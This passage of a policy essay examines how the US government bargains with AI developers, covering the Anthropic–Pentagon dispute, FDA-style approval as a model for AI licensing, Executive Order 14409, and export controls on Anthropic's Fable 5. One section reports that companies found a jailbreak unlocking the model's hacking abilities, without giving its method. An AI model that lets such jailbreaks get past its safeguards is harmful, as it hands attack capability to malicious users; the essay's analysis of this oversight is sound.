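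On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

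Meanwhile, the government kept working with Anthropic. In April 2026, the company announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Amodei also discussed cooperation with senior White House officials that month. The repeated-game model predicts this kind of retreat when the government needs a firm.

### Should a supplier be able to set limits?

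The Pentagon has a good argument that the government, rather than its suppliers, should make military decisions. Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, and voters can remove the president, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. If every supplier wrote its own prohibitions, a commander would have to know which company's model was in each system and what that company allowed. Some terms are also vague. Anthropic might consider a search of a million Americans' travel records mass surveillance, while the FBI might consider it an ordinary investigation. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception.

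The government may also need more than the right to cancel its own contract, because a contractor could build Claude into a targeting system and sell it to the army, which would then depend on a model whose supplier objects to that use. Excluding Claude from subcontracts prevents this. Lin found that Michael's memo had not given this reason and that ordinary purchasing rules already offered ways to deal with subcontractors. But the problem is real and will grow as companies build more products on a few models.

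Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, but it objected to being punished. A buyer that dislikes a seller's terms can normally decline to buy, leaving the seller free to deal with everyone else. Hegseth instead tried to take away Anthropic's other customers. In the model's terms, he was lowering the company's outside option, so refusing would cost it much more than the contract.

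The limit on autonomous weapons was also partly a safety warning, much as a crane maker states the heaviest load a crane can lift without claiming a veto over construction. If a developer believes its model will sometimes attack the wrong people, the army should want to know. A government that punishes such warnings will probably hear fewer of them, from any supplier. Former judges, retired military officers and several industry groups supported Anthropic in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google did too, even though their employers stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

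The limit on surveillance is harder to defend as a technical warning because it depends mainly on a view about what the government should be allowed to do. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, accepting both limits would have restricted it little in practice. But the Pentagon would have conceded that a supplier can decide such questions, and other suppliers might then have asked for further limits.

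The Pentagon was entitled to insist on its terms and to stop buying Claude. It had a weak case for going further, especially for ordering unrelated companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. If Americans want limits on AI surveillance that bind every supplier, Congress will have to write them, because the government can avoid a limit in one company's contract by switching to a company willing to leave it out.

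### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the night of Hegseth's order. It allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. OpenAI said it had kept three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes decisions made without a human.

The wording OpenAI published was narrower, barring its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. This is useful protection if a court would enforce it, but those laws and policies already permit some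 of what Anthropic wanted to exclude.

After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stronger language on surveillance within days. The Pentagon agreed not to use the models intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use the models. As written, the new terms matched much of Anthropic's surveillance limit. The word "intentionally" could still allow some collection of Americans' data, such as when an agency is looking for foreigners.

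OpenAI also kept technical controls that Anthropic lacked. It said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared employees involved. OpenAI can therefore see and block some forbidden uses, which it could not do with a usage policy alone. It thus has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. Amodei, a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to The Information, a technology news site.

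The other suppliers seem to have kept less control over how the Pentagon uses their models. xAI agreed to all lawful uses in February. In April, The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly stated that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations, and Google agreed to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements covering classified networks with a larger group of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

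Competition between suppliers helped the Pentagon escape safety limits in this case, although it can also help a government enforce safety duties. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI's announcement three days later made the threat credible. The two limits might have stayed in place if all four developers had refused to drop them, but the government could then have accused the developers of acting as a cartel.

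### Civilian agencies and "woke AI"

President Trump had already used civilian purchasing to influence how AI models answer questions. His July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model gives accurate answers and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means its developers have not deliberately built in partisan views, and the order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke these terms, the supplier must pay to remove the system.

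A buyer can reasonably demand accuracy, but neutrality is hard to measure. Two officials could read the same answer about immigration and disagree about whether it was biased. A supplier that can't predict how officials will judge its model has a reason to please them, so a purchasing rule could become a form of political coercion.

The White House budget office softened the order in December 2025. Under its guidance, agencies mostly ask suppliers for documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training, risks and limits, and for a way to report bad answers. Most large developers already published similar documents, so the guidance probably changed little, though it gave agencies a contractual right to the information.

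The General Services Administration, which manages purchasing for much of the government, proposed a more demanding clause in March 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic. Suppliers would have to let the government use their models for any lawful purpose, and their systems could not refuse requests on the basis of the company's discretionary policies. The proposal also included duties that protect the government, such as reporting incidents and not training commercial models on its data.

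The ban on refusals could remove useful safeguards. Few laws forbid a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus more contagious, so refusals to do so usually result from the developer's policy. If the clause applied to such refusals, a supplier would have to sell the government a version without them, which a careless employee or a thief with a stolen password could misuse. The CDC's trouble with Claude shows that some government scientists need fewer restrictions. But Anthropic solved that problem by arranging suitable access for one agency, which is safer than removing the safeguards for every civil servant.

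### What safety duties purchasing has added

US government purchasing rules have added a few safety duties, mainly for the government's own use of AI. Budget office memos from April 2025 require agencies to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's benefits, health care or liberty, before using them. Agencies must also assess the systems' likely effects, monitor them and provide human oversight, and they are supposed to write contracts that allow the testing. The rules can protect a veteran whose claim an AI system wrongly rejects, but they exempt national security systems and don't require tests of whether a model could help an outsider carry out an attack.

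The defence budget act for 2026 addresses the concerns about frontier models more directly. It required the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys, covering theft and tampering, and to apply them to contractors. Biden's order on data centres included a similar duty to protect model weights. The Pentagon has its own reason to enforce the standards, because an enemy that stole a military model could study it for weaknesses.

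The Pentagon thus wanted only the safety duties that protected its own operations, and it used far more pressure to remove limits than to add any. A different administration could use the same contracts to demand tests for dangerous abilities before release, and could use the powers that the appeals court has now approved to punish a developer that refused. Supporters of AI safety might welcome such tests, but they should worry that the way this power is used depends so heavily on who holds it.

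Congress could make the purpose less dependent on the administration by writing the duties into law. In July 2026, a Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A bipartisan bill in October would go further on disclosure. It would direct the defense secretary to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

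## Drug approval: a licence to sell in exchange for evidence

Drug companies need approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in a way that frontier developers don't need Pentagon contracts. A company may not sell a new drug in the country until it has given the agency evidence that the drug is safe and works, and the agency has approved it.

Some people want AI companies to face a similar requirement. In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a process in which AI models would have to be proven safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, 2026, *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*). Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped create modern AI, called for FDA-style approval in October (Shibu, 2026, *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

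### How a drug reaches the market

Congress created the drug approval system in response to disasters. In 1937, an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, many of them children with sore throats. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models, recounts that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

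Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object within 60 days. In 1960, an FDA medical officer named Frances Kelsey began holding up thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, by repeatedly asking its American distributor for more data. Doctors then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. It also required the agency to approve each drug explicitly, so a drug now stays off the market if officials do nothing.

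A new drug now goes through five steps:

1. The company tests the compound in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials. The agency has 30 days to stop the trials from starting.
2. The company tests the drug on people in three phases. Phase 1 usually looks for a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 measures benefits and side effects in hundreds or thousands. All this can take a decade.
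3. The company submits its results. FDA scientists check the analysis, and inspectors can visit factories and trial sites. The review usually takes six to ten months.
4. The agency approves the drug for a particular use, refuses it or asks for more evidence.
5. After approval, the company must report side effects. The agency can order further studies, add warnings or begin withdrawing the drug.

### Why the right to sell is strong leverage

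In the repeated-game model, a duty is only as strong as the government's willingness to withdraw a privilege after a breach. Requiring approval before sale largely avoids this problem. Outside the trials, no patients depend on the drug yet, and the company has no sales of it to lose, so officials can enforce their terms by withholding approval until the company meets them.

The licence is also worth the drug's entire profit, so companies will spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials to get it. Competitors need a licence for their drugs too, so a company doesn't fall behind by running its trials properly. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (Meyers West and Kak, 2024) contrasts this incentive with the fines that regulators impose on technology companies, which rich firms can treat as a routine expense.

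The burden of proof is on the drug company, which has to wait if the FDA's reviewers are unconvinced. In *An FDA for AI?*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who had studied the FDA for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Dunlop pointed out that Britain's AI Safety Institute had negotiated early access to models but still had to find the dangers itself. If its testers run out of time, the developer can release the model anyway.

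Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell add another reason in a 2024 paper also called *An FDA for AI?*. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a very profitable firm will soon need the agency's approval again and has good reason not to deceive it. *Certified Safe* predicts that AI developers would have the same incentive, because their models become outdated within about a year. It suggests that Boeing may have been more willing to mislead regulators about the 737 MAX because it seldom needs approval for a new type of aircraft.

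### Extra months of protection for studies in children

The FDA also offers companies smaller privileges in exchange for particular duties. Historically, only about 20% of the drugs prescribed for children had been properly tested in children, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*, an article on measuring children's health. In 1997, Congress began rewarding companies that carried out studies the FDA requested with six extra months of exclusivity, during which the state keeps competing versions of a drug off the market. The six months cover sales to adults as well.

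Between 1998 and May 2008, the programme produced more than 300 studies and 148 changes to drug labels, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. About half the studies tested whether a drug worked in children, and most of the rest examined its safety or how children's bodies processed it.

But the reward bore little relation to the cost. Li and colleagues (2007) studied nine drugs and found net returns ranging from a loss of about $9 million to a gain of more than $500 million. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* reports their conclusion that the programme overpaid companies with best-selling drugs.

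*The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative* summarises Sinha and colleagues' (2018) study of 141 later trials. The trials led to 29 extended approved uses, three new approved uses and new safety information for 16 drugs. The median investment was $36.4 million and the median net return was $176 million. Sinha and colleagues suggested that the government might consider paying for such studies directly.

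*Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* gives figures for four drugs:

| Drug | Trials | Estimated revenue from six extra months | Approved for children afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunitinib | 2 | $65 million | No |
| Dasatinib | 5 | $389 million | Yes |
| Eribulin | 3 | $42 million | No |
| Ruxolitinib | 2 | $741 million | No |

The 12 trials cost the companies $156 million and brought in about $1.24 billion in revenue, nearly eight times as much. A pill costs little to make, so most of the difference was probably profit. Patients and insurers paid for it because they had to wait longer for cheap generic versions.

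The programme gets two things right. The company has to finish the studies before it receives anything, so the government never has to take a reward back. The company also gets the six months even if the drug proves useless or harmful in children, which removes one reason to hide a bad result. A government that rewarded AI developers for testing whether their models could help build weapons should do the same, because a developer rewarded only for reassuring results will look for tests that are likely to produce them.

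Timing is a worse problem, since all four cancer drugs earned their exclusivity 11 to 13 years after they first went on sale. The extra months come at the end of a drug's protected life, so a company gains little by finishing its study early, and meanwhile doctors treat children without the results. A study of an AI model would be nearly useless if it arrived even two years late.

Since 2003, the FDA has also been able to require studies of drugs that many children are likely to use. The FDA could therefore order some of the research that the government rewards, which makes it harder to tell how much of that research companies did because of the reward.

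### Selling first and proving the benefit later

In 1992, the FDA began granting accelerated approval to drugs for serious diseases. A company can start selling once a trial shows a change that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. For example, a cancer drug might be approved because it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In return, the company must run confirmatory trials to find out.

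This reverses the order of the paediatric trade. The company gets its revenue immediately and may lose it if the confirmatory trial fails, so it has a reason to delay the trial.

Many companies have been slow to finish the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 drug applications with accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of them had trials past their original completion dates. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that, among 102 uses of cancer drugs that eventually won regular approval, drugs with little benefit or with safety concerns at the start took longer to get it. Companies may have delayed bad news, although a small benefit also takes longer to detect. *Evaluating Food and Drug Administration approved gastrointestinal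 cancer drugs* found that, of 14 recent accelerated approvals for these cancers, ten were still waiting for full approval, one had received it and three were no longer in force.

The FDA can keep a new drug off the market by waiting, but even a failed trial did not quickly remove one already on sale. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* lists slow withdrawal among the main criticisms of the programme. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, went on sale in 2011. A large trial found in 2019 that it didn't work, and FDA staff proposed withdrawing it the next year. The company contested the decision, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023, four years after the trial.

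In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report their progress every six months. The law also created a faster way to withdraw a drug, with a quick appeal for the company, and the FDA set out this procedure in guidance in December 2024, according to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*. The power to require an early start to the trial probably matters most, because the FDA can use it before the company is allowed to sell the drug.

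AI developers would probably welcome a similar arrangement that let them release a model immediately and finish the safety tests within a year. By then, millions of people might depend on the model, and the developer might already have replaced it.

### Vouchers for faster review

A company that develops a drug for certain diseases can earn a priority review voucher, which gives a different drug a faster review. Congress introduced the vouchers in 2007 for tropical diseases and later extended them to rare diseases in children. The FDA aims to complete a priority review in six months instead of ten. The company can use its voucher for a more profitable drug or sell the voucher to another company. The first sale, in 2014, raised $67.5 million, and AbbVie paid $350 million for a voucher in 2015.

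The vouchers cost the government little money but take up a good deal of staff time. FDA officials told government auditors that the reviews made it harder to set priorities according to public health, as the American consumer group CSPI (2026) noted in a letter to the agency.

Some vouchers also rewarded work that companies had already done, which fails Mazzucato and Rodrik's additionality test. Knight Therapeutics received one in 2014 for miltefosine, a tropical parasite treatment that India had approved 12 years earlier, and sold the voucher to Gilead for $125 million.

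In June 2025, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a different kind of voucher. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* promises a decision in one to two months. A company can't sell the voucher and must use it for the drug that earned it. A drug qualifies by serving at least one of five national priorities. Three are medical: responding to a health crisis, offering an innovative treatment and meeting a large unmet need. The other two are making drugs in America and making them affordable.

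The vouchers were openly a trade. When FDA announced the second batch, it described the winners as products whose makers had "agreed to increase affordability", move manufacturing to the United States or address an unmet need. HHS's *FDA Awards First-Ever National Priority Vouchers to Nine Sponsors* (2025) mentioned "Most Favored Nation pricing", President Trump's demand that Americans pay no more than patients in other rich countries. On 6 November 2025, the White House announced price deals with Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk, and both companies received vouchers for obesity drugs the same day.

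Faster approval is valuable because patents expire on a fixed date, so a company that starts selling earlier gets more months of patent-protected sales. If a drug will earn $1 billion a year in profit, approval eight months earlier is worth about $670 million. A company might agree to cut some prices in exchange for faster approval.

The FDA has no legal authority to control prices, so the administration used the agency's review queue to get price deals that the agency could not demand. CSPI counted 22 vouchers by May 2026, ten of them for companies that had made price deals with the White House, and found no stated reason for 13 of the awards. The agency published its selection criteria in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the drugs. In April, Trump ordered the agency to give vouchers to suitable psychedelic drugs, and it issued three within six days.

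The rush affected reviewers too. The dermatology division reportedly had to work on nothing but one voucher drug and still asked for more time. Sanofi asked to withdraw its diabetes drug from the programme because a political appointee had become involved in the review. Companies rarely give back a privilege, and Sanofi presumably worried that doctors would distrust an approval that looked political.

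The programme sped up some good drugs, including the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, and the FDA said it kept its usual standards of evidence. But the programme may not last. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) says that the agency has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. By then the agency had approved 12 of the 22 drugs with vouchers. Companies with the other vouchers may have made promises about prices or factories in exchange for a fast review that they will no longer get.

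### Has the industry captured the FDA?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA a fee when they apply to sell a drug, and industry fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of regulating human drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy a particular decision. But every five years the agency negotiates the fee programme with industry, including the agency's deadlines for reviews.

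Deadlines may affect safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data. Drugs that went through the FDA's faster pathways between 1997 and 2014 had a 38% higher rate of safety-related label changes after approval, according to research that CSPI cites. The faster approvals may still have been justified, because patients with a fatal disease may reasonably accept a drug with less evidence behind it, knowing that more side effects may be discovered later.

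Many reviewers also go on to work for the industry. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced FDA staff who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs. Of 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies. A reviewer who hopes for such a job may avoid antagonising drug companies, but companies also hire former reviewers for their knowledge of what evidence the agency wants. The study doesn't show that the prospect of an industry job changed any decision.

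The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is harder to excuse. In 2020 almost none of the FDA's outside advisers thought its maker, Biogen, had shown that the drug worked. The agency granted accelerated approval anyway in June 2021, because the drug removed a protein from the brain. A congressional investigation later criticised how closely FDA staff had worked with the company. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then proposed to restrict coverage. *A review of public comments* found that most comments on the proposal cited a lack of evidence of a benefit. Medicare decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, few people bought it, and Biogen abandoned it in 2024.

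Carpenter gives a different account in his 2010 book *Reputation and Power*, arguing that the FDA's power comes largely from its reputation with doctors, scientists, Congress and the public, and that its staff protect this reputation carefully. Approving a dangerous drug would lead to hearings and headlines about the agency, whereas the deaths of patients waiting for a good drug are much less visible. If he is right, the agency is more likely to be too cautious than too friendly to industry.

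Critics who want a weaker FDA object to the same behaviour. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* argues that reviewers slow down trials and demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. It notes that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about as many as ten years earlier, though companies now have many more in development.

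Both accounts are probably right about different decisions. Industry has clearly influenced how fast the agency works and perhaps how gently it treats drugs already on sale. But the agency is far from captured, since it still rejects drugs and companies still spend years on trials they would rather skip. The national priority vouchers suggest that pressure from politicians is now a greater danger.

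### What would change if the product were an AI model

*Certified Safe* outlines a possible approval system for AI, based more on aircraft certification than on drug approval. A developer would need permission to train any model using more than a set amount of computing power. During training, it would agree with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. It could release the model only after passing, and only in the ways the approval allowed.

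According to the proposal, several obstacles are serious enough to defeat the system unless much more research is done. They include writing a complete list of requirements, proving that a model meets them and catching secret use. The proposal also predicts that the computing threshold will become less useful as developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. They think drug-style approval would fit frontier AI badly if a government simply copied it, partly because the product is hard to define. The FDA approves a particular chemical for a particular use, but an AI developer can give the same model new instructions, a web browser or access to a company's files, and a customer can retrain it. The dangerous product may be something a third company built from it. A regulator could approve a model only for specified uses, so that permission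 to offer a chatbot would not cover publishing the weights, but it would then have many more applications to review.

#### What counts as passing

Before a drug trial starts, the company and the FDA can agree on an endpoint, such as how many patients are alive after two years. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* observes that makers of general-purpose AI rarely make claims specific enough to test this way.

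Drug trials can also help put an upper limit on the risk of harms that nobody has seen. Suppose that none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the agency can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1 in 1,000. This calculation assumes that future patients resemble those in the trial, so it doesn't work for an AI model that 3,000 testers failed to misuse. A malicious user may be more skilled than any of the testers and can keep trying until something works. Carpenter and Ezell make a similar point when they contrast AI with a world of "large samples and well-defined risks".

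Narrow dangers are easier to test. A regulator could give one group of biology students the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless task that resembles making a weapon. Such a test has a clear endpoint and a control group. An approval system limited to a few such dangers would miss many others, but officials could at least explain why a model had failed.

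Fewer people can also catch a regulator's mistake in AI than in medicine. Doctors can decline to prescribe a drug and insurers can decline to pay for it, as Medicare did with aducanumab. The AI Now Institute finds no comparable group in AI with both a professional duty to the people affected and the power to refuse. Employers and banks often choose the AI systems they use on other people.

#### Updates after approval

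A drug stays the same after approval, apart from changes the company must report, but AI developers constantly change their models and the software around them. If each change needed a six-month review, companies would delay safety fixes too. For medical software, the FDA can already approve a plan that describes future changes and how the company will test them. The company can then make those changes without a new application. A similar plan could allow routine updates to an AI model but require a new review if the developer gave it much stronger abilities or access to new tools.

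A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off the same day, which is easier than recalling a drug. Once the model's weights are public, it can't be withdrawn, so a regulator should demand much stronger evidence before allowing their release.

#### Use inside the company

A drug earns its maker nothing until it is sold, but an AI developer can benefit from using a model internally long before release, the stage that worried Stix and colleagues. The right to sell therefore gives a government much less leverage over internal use. A slow review could make the problem worse, because a developer waiting six months for approval would have its best model to itself for that time and could use it to get further ahead.

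The regulator would therefore have to act earlier. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) is sceptical of most new AI rules, but thinks that requiring tests before a company uses a model to develop its successor is more practical than banning self-improving AI. He asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model was safe enough. Secret use would also be hard to detect, and *Certified Safe* relies mainly on employees to report it. A government could make the licence to sell conditional on honest reporting of internal use, and a developer would have a reason to comply because it would want to keep the licence for its next model.

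#### Who would run it

Stein put the FDA's staff at about 18,000. The closest American equivalent for AI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but Congress approved at most $10 million in January to expand it, according to Goldman. An AI regulator would need far fewer people than the FDA because it would have far fewer products to review. But it would need enough experts to check developers' evidence itself, and they would be expensive to hire.

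An FDA-style approval process for AI would also need protection from the White House. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, opposes approval for AI because he expects it to lead to regulatory capture and let presidents punish companies they dislike. Yet he considers it better than the administration's informal control over AI, which began in June 2026 after an order that, according to Just Security, ruled out an "FDA for AI". A process created by Congress would give companies published reasons for decisions and a chance to appeal.

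Londoño's comparison is persuasive, but the national priority vouchers show that a law is not enough if it lets officials decide whose application goes first. A law for AI should also set the order of reviews and forbid the regulator from considering a company's prices, politics or investment plans.

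## Permission to release AI models in the United States

No American law requires companies to get government approval before releasing an AI model. In June 2026, the Trump administration began to control releases anyway. It first requested early access to powerful models. By the end of the month, it had forced one developer to take its best model offline and persuaded another to hold back a launch.

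### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

President Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities. Much of the order is about defending American computer systems. Section 3 deals with new AI models:

- **A classified benchmark.** Agencies had 60 days to develop secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
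- **The "covered frontier model".** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides which models are capable enough to count.
- **Government access.** A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
- **Trusted partners.** Developers and officials together choose who else gets the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences.

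The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Another clause says the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than 30 days.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may come weeks before the public release. If the partners then have the model for a month, the public waits two months. The order's definition is also narrow. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

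A developer that takes part gives up some time, some choice over its first customers and some secrecy about its most valuable product. In return, it can find out whether its model is covered, and officials will share their assessments "as appropriate". The order also calls for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but it offers no money, contract or legal protection. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether such an exchange will work.

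Developers would probably benefit most from the government's knowledge. In a June policy proposal, OpenAI pointed out that the federal government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. But if a new model brings in an extra $400 million a month, as in the invented example used earlier, a 30-day delay would cost the developer up to $400 million. The cost would be much lower if the government tested the model while the developer was still finishing its own checks. Even so, in the repeated-game model, a firm interested only in money would decline, because the order offers almost nothing that the government could later withdraw.

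### The earlier testing agreements

Some developers were already letting the government test their models. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Many other leading developers joined the voluntary testing in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

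| | Commerce testing agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI, a civilian testing body | The NSA and other security agencies |
| What they look for | Several dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons | Hacking ability |
| Who chooses the early users | The developer | The developer and the government |
| Stated penalty for refusing | None | None |

The order gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The NSA knows more than any civilian agency about how skilled attackers work, so its tests may well be better. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that finds unknown flaws. It is also less likely to publish what it learns, whereas the AI Safety Institute published results from its early tests.

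### Eighteen days of export controls

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a limited group, and Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop giving either version to any foreign national, including those living in the United States and its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone within hours.

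Officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. They said Amazon and five other companies had found one that opened up the model's full hacking abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable.

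Anthropic disputed this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and private organisations. None of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

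Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the letter gave no details of the danger. The administration's motives were also unclear. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts, celebrated the controls. But the danger was plausible. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* says that Anthropic itself had considered the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If the safeguards were easy to get around, the public effectively had access to that version.

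The government then relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he reserved the right to change the licence requirements later. On 30 June, he lifted the controls on both versions, and Fable returned the next day.

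The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic made three promises in exchange: to find and deal with security risks, to help write standards for later models, and to tell the government about any malicious activity. Anthropic also announced new pre-release testing with the government and began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating how serious jailbreaks are.

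Anthropic had accepted safety obligations to sell its model again. But it did so under threat, because refusing would have left it much worse off than it had been on 11 June. The obligations may not have added much, since Anthropic said it was already monitoring for attacks and testing with the government. The common scale could be the most useful result, because the dispute was about severity.

### GPT-5.6 and the framework nobody could read

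OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready for release that June, but the government asked it to limit the launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Using the invented figures from earlier, those 12 days would have cost OpenAI up to $160 million.

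OpenAI had good reason to agree, because the government had just shown that it could restrict a developer's best model. The June controls changed the bargain in the executive order, although the order's text stayed the same. A developer that cooperates now protects its income from the model, which is worth far more than anything the order offers. The government may get this cooperation even if it sends no more letters.

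In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had also begun dictating which companies could use new models early, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. In the same report, a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

On 4 August, officials showed the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies at the White House. They did not publish it, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy. *Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers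 would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which makes the tests more realistic but leaves less time to fix any problems.

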